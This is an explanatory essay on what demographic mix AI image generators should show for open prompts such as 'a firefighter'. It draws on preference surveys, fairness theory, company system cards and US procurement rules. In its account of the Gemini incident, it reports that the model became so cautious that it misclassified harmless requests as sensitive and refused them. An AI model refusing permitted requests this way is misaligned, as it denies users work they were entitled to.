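| Role | Same as own estimate | More even, same majority | Exactly even | Majority reversed | More lopsided than own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 18 | 43 | 5 | 16 | 12 |
| Firefighter | 32 | 14 | 4 | 10 | 37 |
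| Nurse | 26 | 29 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Kindergarten teacher | 30 | 21 | 3 | 8 | 33 |
| Terrorist | 24 | 23 | 3 | 13 | 32 |
| Thief | 26 | 14 | 4 | 12 | 31 |

Across all six roles, 26% matched their own estimate exactly, 5% chose equal numbers and 12% made the usual majority a minority. Another 14% wanted all ten people to be of the typical sex, even though they had said that some people in the role were not. Richter and colleagues suspect this group wanted typical examples and didn't much care about variety.

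The 26% figure is probably too low as a measure of how many people were trying to match their estimate. An exact match required them to remember one of 15 answers, and about a third of all participants missed theirs by exactly one person in ten. If all of those misses were slips of memory, about 60% were trying to match their estimate. Some were presumably deliberate, so the real figure is likely between 26% and 60%.

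The 12% figure probably overstates support for reversing the gender majority. People reversed it about as often for terrorists and thieves as for nurses and firefighters, and asking for mostly female terrorists serves no obvious social goal, so many of these answers may be careless clicks. The share was a little higher for chief executives, so some of the support in that case may be real.

Chief executives are also the role that least fits the claim in the paper's title that users prefer real proportions to idealised ones. Some 64% of participants wanted fewer male chief executives than they believed there were, compared with 28% who wanted fewer male firefighters. Perhaps people see the shortage of women at the top of companies as an injustice and the shortage of women firefighters as a fact of life, but Richter and colleagues didn't ask. They found no systematic difference between admired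 and despised roles, or between mostly male and mostly female ones, though they could easily have missed such a difference with only six roles.

People's estimates of the share of men were the only factor that clearly predicted the share they wanted in the pictures. Their sex and their scores on a questionnaire about sexism did not. Someone whose estimate was 10 percentage points higher wanted only about 4.5 to 7 points more men, depending on what else the analysis took into account.

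### Choosing a policy in words

Sim and colleagues put the question in words. At the end of their third study, 525 Americans chose the policy they preferred for how an image generator shows men and women in different professions:

| Policy | Chosen by |
|---|---|
| Accurate numbers, even if society has gender disparities | 44% |
| Equal numbers, whatever the real distribution | 32.4% |
| It doesn't matter | 18.3% |
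| More women than men, if it helps reduce inequality | 4% |
| Exaggerated numbers that amplify real disparities | 1.3% |

The fourth option isn't quite a counter-stereotypic default, which would also show mostly male nurses, so anyone who wanted every stereotype reversed had no matching option.

What these participants had just seen in the simulated generator may have affected their choice. Women who had seen only objects mostly chose accuracy. Among women who had seen balanced or counter-stereotypic workers, the most common choice was equal numbers of women and men. Men favoured accuracy whatever they had seen. Sim and colleagues suggest that women may be more open to changes that favour their own group, while men may resist changes that seem to threaten their status.

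The evidence for this shift is modest. Each group had only about 85 women, and the researchers tested women and men separately, which doesn't show that the two reacted differently. The pictures also made no significant difference to how acceptable participants rated each policy.

### Why equality does better in words

The most obvious explanation is that equality is an attractive principle, but a picture of five male and five female firefighters looks odd to someone who believes that four in five are men. People asked about a general policy can also think of whichever professions they like. The other survey included thieves and terrorists, but that can't explain the gap, because only 5% chose equal numbers of chief executives.

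The number of options probably matters at least as much. Someone might think 20% of chief executives are women and want to see 35%. She can get close to that with the 11 pictures, but among the policies she has to choose between accuracy and full equality, and might well choose equality. Across the four occupations that Richter and colleagues used, about 27% of participants chose a mix between their own estimate and an even split, and another 5% chose the even split itself. The total, 32%, is the same as the share who chose equality in words. The match is partly luck, since some of those people had only misremembered their estimate, but it suggests that the results of the two surveys may differ less than they seem to.

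Estimating the real share first could also push people towards it. Richter and colleagues used the decoy questions to prevent this, but someone who has answered "8 out of 10" and then sees pictures of exactly ten people can easily give a consistent answer. The participants in the other survey hadn't given estimates, but two-thirds of them had just seen balanced or reversed pictures, which may have pushed some of the women away from the real share.

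Support for exaggeration also differs between the surveys. Only 1.3% chose it as a policy, but 27% of the people choosing among pictures picked a mix more lopsided than their own estimate. Memory slips explain some of the difference. The wording probably explains some of the rest, because few people will endorse "amplifying gender disparities", while a picture of ten male firefighters may just look like a good picture of firefighters.

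### What users pick, and what they fail to notice

The way people use pictures fits the second reaction. Kay and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a set of eight image search results matched an occupation. Sets with more men got higher ratings for male-dominated jobs, as did sets with more women for female-dominated jobs. For a job split evenly between the sexes, neither kind of set was rated clearly higher.

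Their fitted equation can be used to estimate roughly how each default might affect perceived quality. Suppose 20% of workers in a job are women, as in software development, and half of users would give a proportional set a good rating. About 55% would do so if the set had 2% women, about 41% if it had equal numbers of women and men, and about 28% if it had only women. The margins of error are wide, but a developer who replaced an amplified default with an equal one should expect some users to think the product had become worse.

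Their choices for the imaginary business presentation followed the same pattern. In a job where a fifth of workers are women, the odds of being chosen were roughly one and a half times as high for a picture of a man as for a picture of a woman. This preference remained after Kay and colleagues controlled for how professional, competent or odd the people in the pictures looked, and male and female participants showed it about equally. But participants rated the results on how well they matched the search term, so a high rating doesn't mean that the person thinks women ought to appear less often.

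A good rating can also mean that the user hasn't noticed an imbalance. Otterbacher, Checco and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating User Perception of Gender Bias in Image Search*, showed 281 people in Britain, the United States and India grids of nine Google images. Results for "smart person" were mostly men, and results for "warm person" mostly women. Of the 280 people in the analysis, only 70 rated the "smart person" images as not objective and only 92 the "warm person" images, compared with 28 for pictures of hot air balloons.

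People who scored higher on benevolent sexism were less likely to object to either set. Richter and colleagues found no link to sexism in their survey, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. Their survey used a different questionnaire, and its 11 pictures made the numbers of men and women obvious. Most users of an image generator see one batch at a time, with nothing beside it for comparison.

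### Race, nationality and other countries

Both preference surveys covered only sex, and only Americans took part. Their results may not carry over to race, where matching the national average could leave a small group out of nearly every picture, or to countries with different ideas about work and equality. There is much less evidence on race and on other countries.

Barve, Mao and colleagues interviewed 17 people for *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) about prompts that included nationalities, such as "a Bangladeshi person". The original pictures often showed traditional clothes, markets and rural scenes. After a language model rewrote the prompts to reduce stereotypes, the pictures showed city streets, social events and offices. In 153 comparisons, participants preferred the set from the rewritten prompts 47% of the time and the original set 43%, and had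 no clear preference in the rest.

That is close to an even split, and the same person could want both. One participant expected a Bangladeshi person to have dark skin and facial hair, yet was disappointed to see no men among the pictures of "a beautiful person". The rewriting changed clothes, settings and the number of people all at once, so the comparison can't show which of these changes anyone preferred. It does suggest that depicting a nationality involves more than getting the proportions of different groups right, since a model could show the right mix of Bangladeshi men and women and still put all of them in a market.

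*An Image of Society* did cover race, but it measured viewers' sense of belonging, not what they wanted to be shown. Someone might feel more at home in a profession after seeing balanced pictures and still think an image generator should show the real proportions.

Researchers have also tried to give more people a say. University of Illinois' *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI* describes a project on how models should handle open prompts such as "a CEO" or "a nurse", which aims to include teenagers, people with disabilities, people of colour and people from the Global South. According to Penn State, the researchers had 177 participants from around the world try different ways of sharing decision-making power. One of the project's questions is whether the result of a vote reflects what most participants value, which isn't guaranteed. In the policy survey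 by Sim and colleagues, accuracy would win a vote as the most popular option, even though more than half of the participants chose something else.

### How much weight do preferences deserve?

Users' preferences are good evidence of what they expect from an open prompt. Someone who asks for a firefighter usually wants a picture that an audience will recognise, and a developer has reason to supply one. But these preferences are weaker evidence for a proportional default than the survey by Richter and colleagues first suggests, because they matched the proportions people believed to be real, and those beliefs may be wrong.

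People who choose pictures that match their own estimate of the share of women in a job might want the truth, or they might want what looks familiar. Participants estimated that 20% of chief executives are women, but the official American figure is 33% and the Fortune 500 figure is 11%. If people want the truth, developers should use the official or Fortune 500 figure, but doing so would disappoint people who want the familiar. Researchers could test which they want by telling some participants the official share before they choose. Those who want accuracy should then choose pictures closer to it.

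The survey questions were also about groups, whereas many users ask for a picture of one person. A participant who wants two women among ten firefighters hasn't said whether she would accept a single picture of a woman for the prompt "a firefighter". She might, since women do the job, or she might want a typical firefighter when only one is shown.

Preferences may also depend on the default. If people want pictures that match their estimates, and years of use shift those estimates, an equal or amplified default could slowly create some of its own support. A developer could then learn little from users' approval about whether its default was right.

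The people most affected by a picture often aren't the ones who asked for it. For example, hundreds of pupils may read a careers leaflet made by one designer. Defenders of a proportional default can fairly point out that women in the survey by Richter and colleagues wanted realistic mixes about as much as men did, even for roles in which women are scarce. But those women were from the general public, and a woman who works as an engineer might answer differently. User preference should therefore carry most weight when only the person who requested the picture will see it, and less when it will be shown to others.

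Richter and colleagues don't think that users' preferences settle the ethical question either. They accept that designers may put an ideal ahead of what users want, but argue that they should then state their value judgements openly. OpenAI has likewise treated public opinion as advice. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave, and changed its published rules in response to some of the disagreements.

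Letting each user decide would avoid imposing one group's preference on everyone. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a system in which users state the mix of people they want, such as equal numbers of doctors with light, medium and dark skin, and a language model writes a separate prompt for each group. But a user could also ask for no dark-skinned doctors, and people who see the images wouldn't know about the request. If users don't want the system to rely on population statistics, it shows equal shares unless they change the setting, so its developers still had to choose a default.

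## What are the strongest arguments for each default?

People who agree on every experimental result can still disagree about the right default, because they disagree about what pictures are for and what a company may do to its users. Some of their arguments work only if pictures change the people who see them, but experiments on viewers can't refute the others, which would hold even if nobody's beliefs changed.

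| Argument | Default it supports | What pictures must change |
|---|---|---|
| False pictures misinform | Proportional | Viewers' factual estimates |
| Covert steering lacks consent | Proportional | Nothing |
| Visible inequality is a reason to act | Proportional | Support for remedies |
| Departures from fact cost trust | Proportional | Trust in the model or its maker |
| Repeating present facts preserves past exclusion | Equal or counter-stereotypic | Choices about jobs and courses |
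| Never showing a group wrongs its members | Equal or counter-stereotypic | Nothing, in one version |
| An illustration is not a statistic | Equal or counter-stereotypic | Nothing |
| Purposes differ | The user's or the context's choice | Nothing |

### Matching the facts

Many researchers who audit image models treat official statistics as the right answer. Richter and colleagues give several examples, including an Australian study that faulted generated pictures of medical students for showing too many white men. Asking models to depict the world as it is can therefore mean asking for more diversity.

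The most direct argument for a proportional default is that false pictures misinform people. Someone who comes to believe that half of all software developers are women might conclude that a company with 25% women is doing badly, when it is slightly above average.

This argument works only if the error is large enough to affect a decision and lasts until someone makes it. A single set of pictures is not enough, since replacing a proportional default with an equal one would raise estimates by only about 2 points. Repeated viewing could have a larger effect. The following calculation treats 5 points as the smallest error worth worrying about, which is an arbitrary line, and assumes as before that each set closes 7% of the gap between a viewer's estimate and the pictures. Someone who starts with the right figure and keeps seeing equal numbers of women and men will end up 5 points too high only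 if less than about a quarter of the shift in their estimate fades between sets. If the default shows only women, the limit is about half. Nobody has measured how much of the shift actually fades.

Defenders of an equal default can reply that a more equal society is worth a small error. But pictures misinform people as soon as they make an accurate estimate less accurate, while they benefit society only if they also change what people do, such as whom a manager hires or what a student chooses to study. If pictures change only estimates, an equal default helps only the people who had underestimated the rarer group.

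A second argument concerns consent. Suppose a company thinks more women should become engineers, so it has its model depict half of all engineers as women and tells nobody. People who share the aim may still object to the method. Richter and colleagues worry that a model could nudge users away from their own standards without their noticing. This objection doesn't depend on how large the effect is, because trying to influence people secretly can be wrong even if it fails, much as offering a bribe is wrong even if the official refuses it.

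The usual reply is that no default is neutral. Kay and colleagues include continuing to accept exaggerated results as one of a designer's options, and a company that knows its model shows 2 women among 100 developers is responsible for that number too. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to leave the model alone, but it is less effective against a proportional default, since most people would presumably agree to see accurate pictures if asked.

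Publishing the rule would answer the complaint about secrecy for users who read it, but people reading a leaflet made with the model would still not know about the rule. On balance, the consent argument is a strong reason to disclose an equal default but only a weak reason to reject it.

### Should pictures show inequality?

If women are rare in a profession, a picture that shows them as common hides something people might want to change. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, make a related point about software that tags photographs with descriptive words. They note that giving pictures of Black and white football players the same mix of tags, in order to avoid stereotypes, can amount to denying that race affects people's lives. They also describe a photograph of suffragists marching that gets the tags "people", "walking" and "street",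 which are accurate but leave out the injustice the women were protesting against.

A generated office with equal numbers of men and women could mislead in a similar way. This would matter politically if such pictures made viewers less willing to support remedies for inequality, and if the effect lasted until they voted or set a budget. A shift of one percentage point could decide a close vote. In the closest available experiments, real success stories made some people less inclined to believe in racial barriers, but those experiments used celebrities and executives, not balanced pictures of ordinary workers.

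The argument also assumes that viewers will see a lopsided picture as a problem, but they may take it as normal. Green (2022) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that accurate predictions about people can make differences created by oppression look natural. A viewer who thinks women dislike engineering will find nothing in a picture of ten men in hard hats to suggest otherwise, because it doesn't show why there are no women. A chart with a sentence about the causes would do much more to prompt action.

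### The cost to trust

Richter and colleagues warn that ignoring users' expectations, or trying to educate users through pictures, could provoke a backlash and deepen social divisions. This argument also depends on an effect of pictures, but on trust rather than stereotypes, so it could hold even if pictures never changed a stereotype. One conspicuous failure might be enough to damage trust. Richter and colleagues were still using Gemini's German soldiers as their example in August 2026, more than two years after the event.

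That case is a poor guide to ordinary open prompts, because anyone can check a historical scene against the record. *Generative Discrimination* (Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) lists a pope and the American Founding Fathers among Gemini's other mistakes, which are equally easy to check. A user who asks for software developers and gets two women in a batch of four can't prove a mistake this way, because either default could produce that batch. A proportional default would produce at least two women in fewer than one in five batches, and an equal default in about 69%.

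A developer could therefore avoid most of the embarrassment by following the record for historical prompts and showing equal numbers for open ones. Users would discover the rule only by looking at many batches or reading about an audit. The trust argument rules out an equal default only if their annoyance on discovering it would last and would outweigh the annoyance of people who hardly ever see anyone like themselves. No study described so far compares the two.

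### Facts that come from exclusion

Legal scholars Hacker and colleagues make the opposing case by asking whether 60% of pictures of heart surgeons should show white men if 60% of a country's heart surgeons are white men. They call this an open normative question, but say they favour technology that aims to represent a more equitable society over technology that replicates existing biases. A 2024 paper by Friedrich and colleagues goes further, according to Richter and colleagues, and suggests that temporarily over-representing a group can draw attention to discrimination against it. Because this over-representation is meant to be temporary, a counter-stereotypic default needs some rule for when to stop.

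Part of the disagreement is about what causes the present numbers. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, set out two assumptions that people make, often without saying so, when they design a fair decision procedure. In their example, a university choosing students cares about traits it can't observe directly, such as perseverance, and has to rely on measurements such as test scores.

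The first assumption is "what you see is what you get", which means that the measurements are about right. For any two applicants,

|difference in the real traits − difference in the measurements| ≤ ε

where ε is a small number such as 0.01. The second is "we're all equal", which means that the real traits have almost the same distribution in every group:

distance between any two groups' distributions of the real traits < ε

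If the second assumption holds and the test scores still differ between groups, something has distorted the scores. The university can then avoid discrimination by giving every group similar results. But if the groups do differ, this policy is unfair to the better-performing group. Friedler and colleagues also allow a moral reading of the second assumption, in which the groups do differ, but for reasons outside their control, so the university should disregard the differences.

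*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness (2019)* likewise traces a well-known dispute between fairness measures to different views about causes. People who think women's 20% share of software developers mostly reflects free choices see no need to correct it, but people who think it reflects barriers do, and experiments on pictures can't settle which cause is right.

These papers are about decisions, and their reasoning doesn't automatically extend to pictures. A test score imperfectly measures something hidden, whereas the 20% figure is the actual share of developers who are women. A person can believe that men and women have equal ability, and that sexism explains the whole gap, and still want pictures to show the current workforce. The belief that "we're all equal" supports an equal default only if one also decides that pictures should show who could do the job.

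Even then, the assumption supports equal shares only for groups of equal size. If talent has the same distribution in every racial group and there are no barriers to entry, each group's share of a profession should match its share of the population. In the United States, about 14% of engineers would then be Black and 7% Asian. When AlDahoul and colleagues retrained Stable Diffusion to be inclusive, they aimed to show each of six racial groups about 17% of the time. That target needs a separate justification, such as a wish to make small groups visible.

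### Does repeating the facts preserve them?

Past exclusion explains how the numbers arose, but it gives a developer a reason to depart from them only if repeating them does harm or wrong. Green's work on American courts shows how harm could arise when judges use software to predict which defendants will reoffend. Green argues that discrimination has created conditions that put Black Americans at higher risk of committing crimes. Even a perfectly accurate program would therefore recommend jailing a larger share of Black defendants than of other defendants, and jailing them would in effect punish them for circumstances that injustice created.

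A picture of a man at a computer has a less direct effect. For the comparison to hold, pictures would have to influence hiring or career choices in ways that help keep the numbers where they are. The effect on each person could be very small if enough people see the pictures. Suppose 500,000 girls are choosing what to study, one in twenty would choose engineering, and their interest in it follows a bell curve. Raising the average interest by just 0.01 standard deviations would lead about 500 more girls to choose it. The effect would have to last until they choose, or the pictures would have to keep renewing it.

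An experiment would need nearly 160,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, so the argument from scale is hard to support or refute. Scale would also multiply any harm. If the same pictures discouraged girls by 0.01 standard deviations, about 500 fewer would choose engineering, and the existing studies are far too small to tell the two cases apart.

Green's remedies mostly lie outside the algorithm. For university admissions, he recommends reducing the gap in schooling before anyone applies and creating more routes to a comfortable life without a degree, so that less depends on getting in. The equivalent for engineering might be better physics teaching for girls and workplaces that women don't want to leave. He also discusses the legal scholar Martha Minow's "dilemma of difference", in which treating everyone alike can preserve the results of past injustice,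 while special treatment can stigmatise its recipients. A model that shows only women engineers runs some of the risk of stigma if viewers dismiss them as exceptions.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) explains why trying to close the gap between the world and an ideal can go wrong. In political philosophy, ideal theorists describe a just society and then measure how far the real one falls short. Non-ideal theorists start with an actual injustice, ask what causes it and who is responsible for fixing it, and treat any proposed ideal as a hypothesis about what would help.

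Their example is a system for selecting graduate students in computer science. It must accept men and women at equal rates without using sex as a factor, so it gives extra weight to traits that are more common among women, such as an interest in human-computer interaction. The overall acceptance rates are equal, but the women who benefit are in a field that already has many women, while women applying in machine learning are worse off than before.

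Image models can fail in much the same way. Runway's Gen-4 looked balanced across all jobs combined but exaggerated the real imbalances within individual jobs. Fazelpour and Lipton also worry that companies will use a parity score as proof of fairness and change nothing else. On their approach, the social case for equal depiction needs evidence. A developer could reasonably try an equal default, but would have to say which problem the default should reduce, check whether it does, and drop it if it doesn't.

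### People who never appear

Another argument is meant to work without evidence about viewers. In 2017, Barocas, Crawford, Shapiro and Wallach distinguished representational harms from allocative harms, in which a system unfairly denies people opportunities or resources such as a job or a loan. According to Katzman and colleagues, a system causes representational harm when its outputs affect what people believe or feel about a social group, and so affect the group's standing in society. They stress that this harms the group as a whole, not particular individuals.

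One of the four types they describe is erasure, which implies that a group's members aren't worthy of recognition. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's 1,600 pictures of "a person", none of which showed anyone recognisably Black or Asian, are a clear candidate. But if the harm is a loss of standing, and standing depends on what other people think, the argument still requires that the pictures affect what viewers think.

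Another version of the argument concerns the people missing from the pictures. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, want the term "representational harm" to cover harm to people's thoughts and feelings as well as their behaviour. Hacker and colleagues describe a constant reminder that nobody designed the technology with one's own group in mind. They draw on *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the US Supreme Court held that segregated schools were unequal even if their buildings and teachers were equally good. They say they aren't equating the two harms, only showing that the law can recognise an injury that is hard to measure.

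The comparison still needs evidence. The court relied partly on segregation's effect on people, specifically the feeling of inferiority it gave Black children. For the comparison to hold, seeing one's own group left out of generated pictures would have to cause lasting hurt, not just passing irritation. Researchers could find out by asking people after months of use, but an implicit association test on the general public wouldn't show it.

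The version of the argument that doesn't depend on the images' effects is about respect. If a school photographs every pupil for its prospectus except the only one who uses a wheelchair, she has a complaint even if no reader thinks less of wheelchair users and she never sees the prospectus. An image model differs in that it leaves out no particular person. But a company that learns its model almost never shows some group, and does nothing about it, has still decided that the omission doesn't matter.

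This seems to me a strong argument against amplified defaults, and counting pictures is enough to establish the facts. But it doesn't justify equal shares, because a proportional default also shows women developers, ten times as often as Stable Diffusion XL did.

The complaint is stronger for small groups. If a group makes up 1% of a profession, a user who generates 20 pictures under a proportional default has an 82% chance of seeing no one from that group. A minimum share for small groups would answer the complaint better than equal shares. Hacker and colleagues accept that full equality for every group in every context is impractical when ethnicity, sex, age and disability are all counted. Equal shares of disabled and non-disabled people, for instance, would make half of all pictured workers disabled.

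Defenders of equal depiction can also argue that an illustration isn't a statistic, so it can't be false. This is a fair answer to the charge of lying, but not to the evidence that images change viewers' estimates of the real proportions. It also isn't a reason to prefer equal shares, because it applies just as well to a picture of a male engineer.

### Leaving it to the user or the context

Any single rule will be wrong for some users, because people want different things from pictures. Kay and colleagues point out that someone preparing a business presentation may want an accurate picture of a profession, while another user may want a caricature. A textbook chapter on the labour market should probably show the real proportions. An advertisement for engineering courses may reasonably show the students a university hopes to attract, and a novelist illustrating a scene in a 1950s drawing office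 may need a room full of men.

Katzman and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about tags. A social media company might remove tags for social groups, because a wrong tag can demean people. A service that describes photographs to blind users might keep them, because leaving out who is in a picture could do more harm than an occasional mistake. *The Ethics of Generative AI (2025)* adds that some of what looks like bias may be legitimate cultural specificity or creative variation, and that generative models make such choices visible enough for people to contest.

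Developers can make the demographic mix of generated images adjustable. AlDahoul and colleagues trained 12 variants of Stable Diffusion, one for each combination of six racial groups and two sexes. Their system picks a variant at random for each picture, using probabilities the user can set, so it can produce equal or reversed shares as easily as proportional ones. Hacker and colleagues propose a "corridor", in which companies that build products on a model choose how inclusive its output should be, above a legal minimum. A company running a careers site for nurses in Mozambique knows more about its audience than a model developer in California does.

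The case for letting users choose rests on autonomy and the variety of their purposes, so it holds even if pictures don't influence anyone. Its main weakness is that other people, such as pupils reading a careers leaflet, see the pictures without having chosen the setting. How much that matters does depend on whether the pictures influence them. The pupils have a stake in the setting if the leaflet changes what they believe or choose and the change lasts until they pick their subjects; otherwise, their only complaint is about respect.

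Users also don't always make a choice. Someone who types "a nurse at work" may not have thought about the nurse's sex, and the prompt doesn't show whether the picture is for a textbook or an advertisement. Settings and context can reduce the number of prompts that need a default, but some will still need one.

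## How have developers and governments set the default, and how could a rule be written?

OpenAI and Google have publicly described nearly the same rule for whom to show. Under this rule, the model should follow the user's explicit instructions, keep to the record in historical scenes and otherwise show a range of people. Their descriptions don't specify what share each group should have. Since 2025, the US government has set conditions on the language models it buys, but its order and guidance don't specify shares either.

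### From the world's population to no population

In July 2022, OpenAI changed its image generator DALL·E 2 so that pictures of people would better reflect the diversity of the world's population. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the change applied when a prompt described a person, such as a "firefighter", without specifying race or gender.

The world's population is an odd benchmark for pictures of firefighters. Half of humanity is female, so a model that matched it would show equal numbers of men and women in every job, and would make more than half of all firefighters Asian, wherever the user lived. OpenAI didn't report whether the pictures matched this benchmark. The only figure it gave was that users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds, which could mean a rise from 2% to 24% or from 8% to 96%.

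Some of the imbalance came from OpenAI's own safety work. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that filtering unwanted images out of the training data had created or amplified demographic bias. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which describes that model's risks and safeguards, says women appeared disproportionately in the sexual images that such filters removed, so the company loosened its broadest filters for DALL·E 3.

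For DALL·E 3, OpenAI put the rule into ChatGPT, which rewrote each user's request before passing it to the image model. The people in early testers' images had been mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned the rewriting to add more varied descriptions. It acknowledged that the result might not match the population "of every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region". Fifteen months earlier, the company had named a population that its images were meant to reflect.

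The rewriting had side effects. It sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human traits to things that weren't human. Details about one person could also affect another. When a prompt described a guitarist as Asian and left the violinist's ethnicity open, the violinist tended to look Asian too.

Speed also affected how OpenAI applied the rule. The company scored several versions of the system on how closely the rewritten prompts followed its guidelines. The untuned version scored 60.8, tuned instructions raised this to 64.0, and adding a second language model to revise the rewritten prompts raised it to 77.1. OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0, citing speed, performance and user experience, and so gave up about four-fifths of the total improvement.

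### Gemini's German soldiers

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024. Within three weeks, people were outraged by its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and by its apparent refusal to draw white people (Gizmodo, *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery*, 2024). Google had paused the feature by 22 February (Morris, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, 2024).

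Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained the failure the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But a user who asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, was supposed to get exactly that.

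The tuning failed to allow for prompts that clearly shouldn't produce a range, and the model became so cautious that it misclassified harmless requests as sensitive and refused them.

Google's intended order of priority was therefore reasonable. The German soldiers appeared because Gemini applied its default to a prompt that the historical exception should have covered. A test also has to count refusals, because an audit of finished pictures would have missed half of the problem.

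Raghavan doesn't say what mix of people Google was aiming for. He also doesn't say whether the tuning changed Imagen 2, the underlying image model, or only the instructions that the chatbot passed to it.

### A test that favours equal shares

OpenAI gave its fullest account of a default in March 2025, when it built image generation into its GPT-4o model. According to its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the model should fill in missing details to suit the context and show a relevant range of possibilities, instead of always choosing the most common group. Explicit instructions override these defaults, even if the picture is then historically inaccurate. The company hopes eventually to adapt images from open prompts to the user's location.

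It tested the new system against DALL·E 3:

| | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men, in pictures of one person | 86% | 79% |
| Men, in pictures of groups | 61% | 56% |
| White people, in pictures of one person | 90% | 67% |
| One-person prompts that gave both sexes in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| Average gender entropy, pictures of one person | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Match with expected people in historical and similar prompts | 92% | 97% |

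Shannon entropy measures how evenly the pictures are split. If a share *p* of the people are women, it is

entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The score is 0 when everyone has the same sex and 1 when the split is exactly even. If every prompt had produced 21% women, GPT-4o would have scored 0.74. It averaged only 0.27, so the results for individual prompts were much more one-sided than the overall split. More than half of the prompts produced the same sex 20 times in a row.

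OpenAI states that there is no single correct balance, but this conflicts with its plan to improve the model by raising its entropy, which is highest when shares are equal. For software developers, a proportional default with 20.3% women would score 0.73, as would a default that reversed the real proportions and showed 79.7% women. An equal default would score 1. A team that keeps raising this score will therefore move towards equal shares, even if nobody has chosen them as the goal.

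Counting the prompts that produce both sexes is a better test for exaggeration. Twenty pictures of software developers would include at least one woman and one man about 99% of the time under a proportional default, but only 33% of the time under the amplified default of 2% women. A model can therefore do well on this measure without showing equal numbers of women and men.

OpenAI's next system cards contain no such tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, don't address whom to depict when the prompt leaves it open, though the September card reports tests for sexual content, hate, violence and other prohibited material. Neither card shows whether the aims of 2025 still apply. OpenAI's more detailed explanations, from 2022 and 2023, concern DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, which it was due to retire on 12 May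 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*.

### The US government as a customer

In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires models to be truthful when users ask for factual information. It also bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into the output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find them.

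Pictures are prominent in the order's reasoning. Its first example is a model, evidently Gemini, that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. Its list of objectionable practices includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". But the order covers only models that generate "natural-language responses", so it doesn't directly bind stand-alone image generators.

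The order also doesn't define unmanipulated representation. If a language model depicts nearly every software developer as a man because of its training data, nobody has intentionally encoded a judgment, so the neutrality principle doesn't clearly require a correction. An undisclosed equal default would be more open to challenge, because somebody chose it. But the order tells the budget office to let vendors meet the principle's transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt or the model's specifications. On this reading, a company could keep an equal default if it told users about it.

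The White House budget office issued that guidance in December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, requires agencies to ask vendors of language models for at least four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a card describing the model, system or data
- resources that help users
- a way to report outputs that violate the principles

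Agencies can also ask for system prompts and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. For image generators, agencies must apply the guidance to their document requests only "where practicable". The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

Agencies have since turned the principles into contract terms. A clause from the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding ideological judgments. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately. The government may run its own tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias.

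The Pentagon kept the original language. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that a 20 October memo gives purchasing staff contract templates they can adapt to enforce the "Unbiased AI Principles", and that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory.

### Three ways to reach a target

A developer who has chosen a target still has to make the model hit it. The simplest method adds the missing attributes to the prompt:

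1. A language model checks whether the prompt calls for a person and which traits it leaves open.
2. A program draws those traits at random from the target shares. For a target of 20% women, it writes "a woman" into one prompt in five on average.
3. The image model draws the completed prompt.

This works without retraining, but only if the image model follows the request. Dai and colleagues found that Qwen-Image followed just 54% of requests for the less stereotypical attribute in the hardest scenes. If the target were 50% women in such a scene, fewer than 30% of the pictures would show a woman. The developer would have to measure the shortfall and request women more often to compensate.

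A general instruction to be diverse is much less precise than a random draw. In tests by Raza and colleagues, Google's Imagen 4.0 depicted no women among ten software engineers under the plain prompt and nine under a prompt that asked for diversity. Its pictures of chief executives went from all white to mostly Asian, with no white people. A likely reason is that the model applies the instruction to each picture without information about the other nine, so it may depict the less expected person every time.

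A second method is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected examples. AlDahoul and colleagues used it to make the 12 variants of Stable Diffusion from which their system picks at random. For each variant, they generated pictures of people of one race and sex in 21 professions. They then fine-tuned the model on those pictures with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

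The result was close to equal shares of men and women, even for professions the researchers had left out of training. Across eight professions and eight attributes such as "intelligent", the standard deviation of the gender shares fell from 40.3 percentage points to 2.7, where zero would mean an exactly even split every time. AlDahoul and colleagues also tried putting the language model GPT-4 between the user and the image model, which greatly reduced the imbalance.

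The tests used only single-person portraits. A variant trained on images of Asian women might fill a whole office with Asian women, so group scenes would need separate testing.

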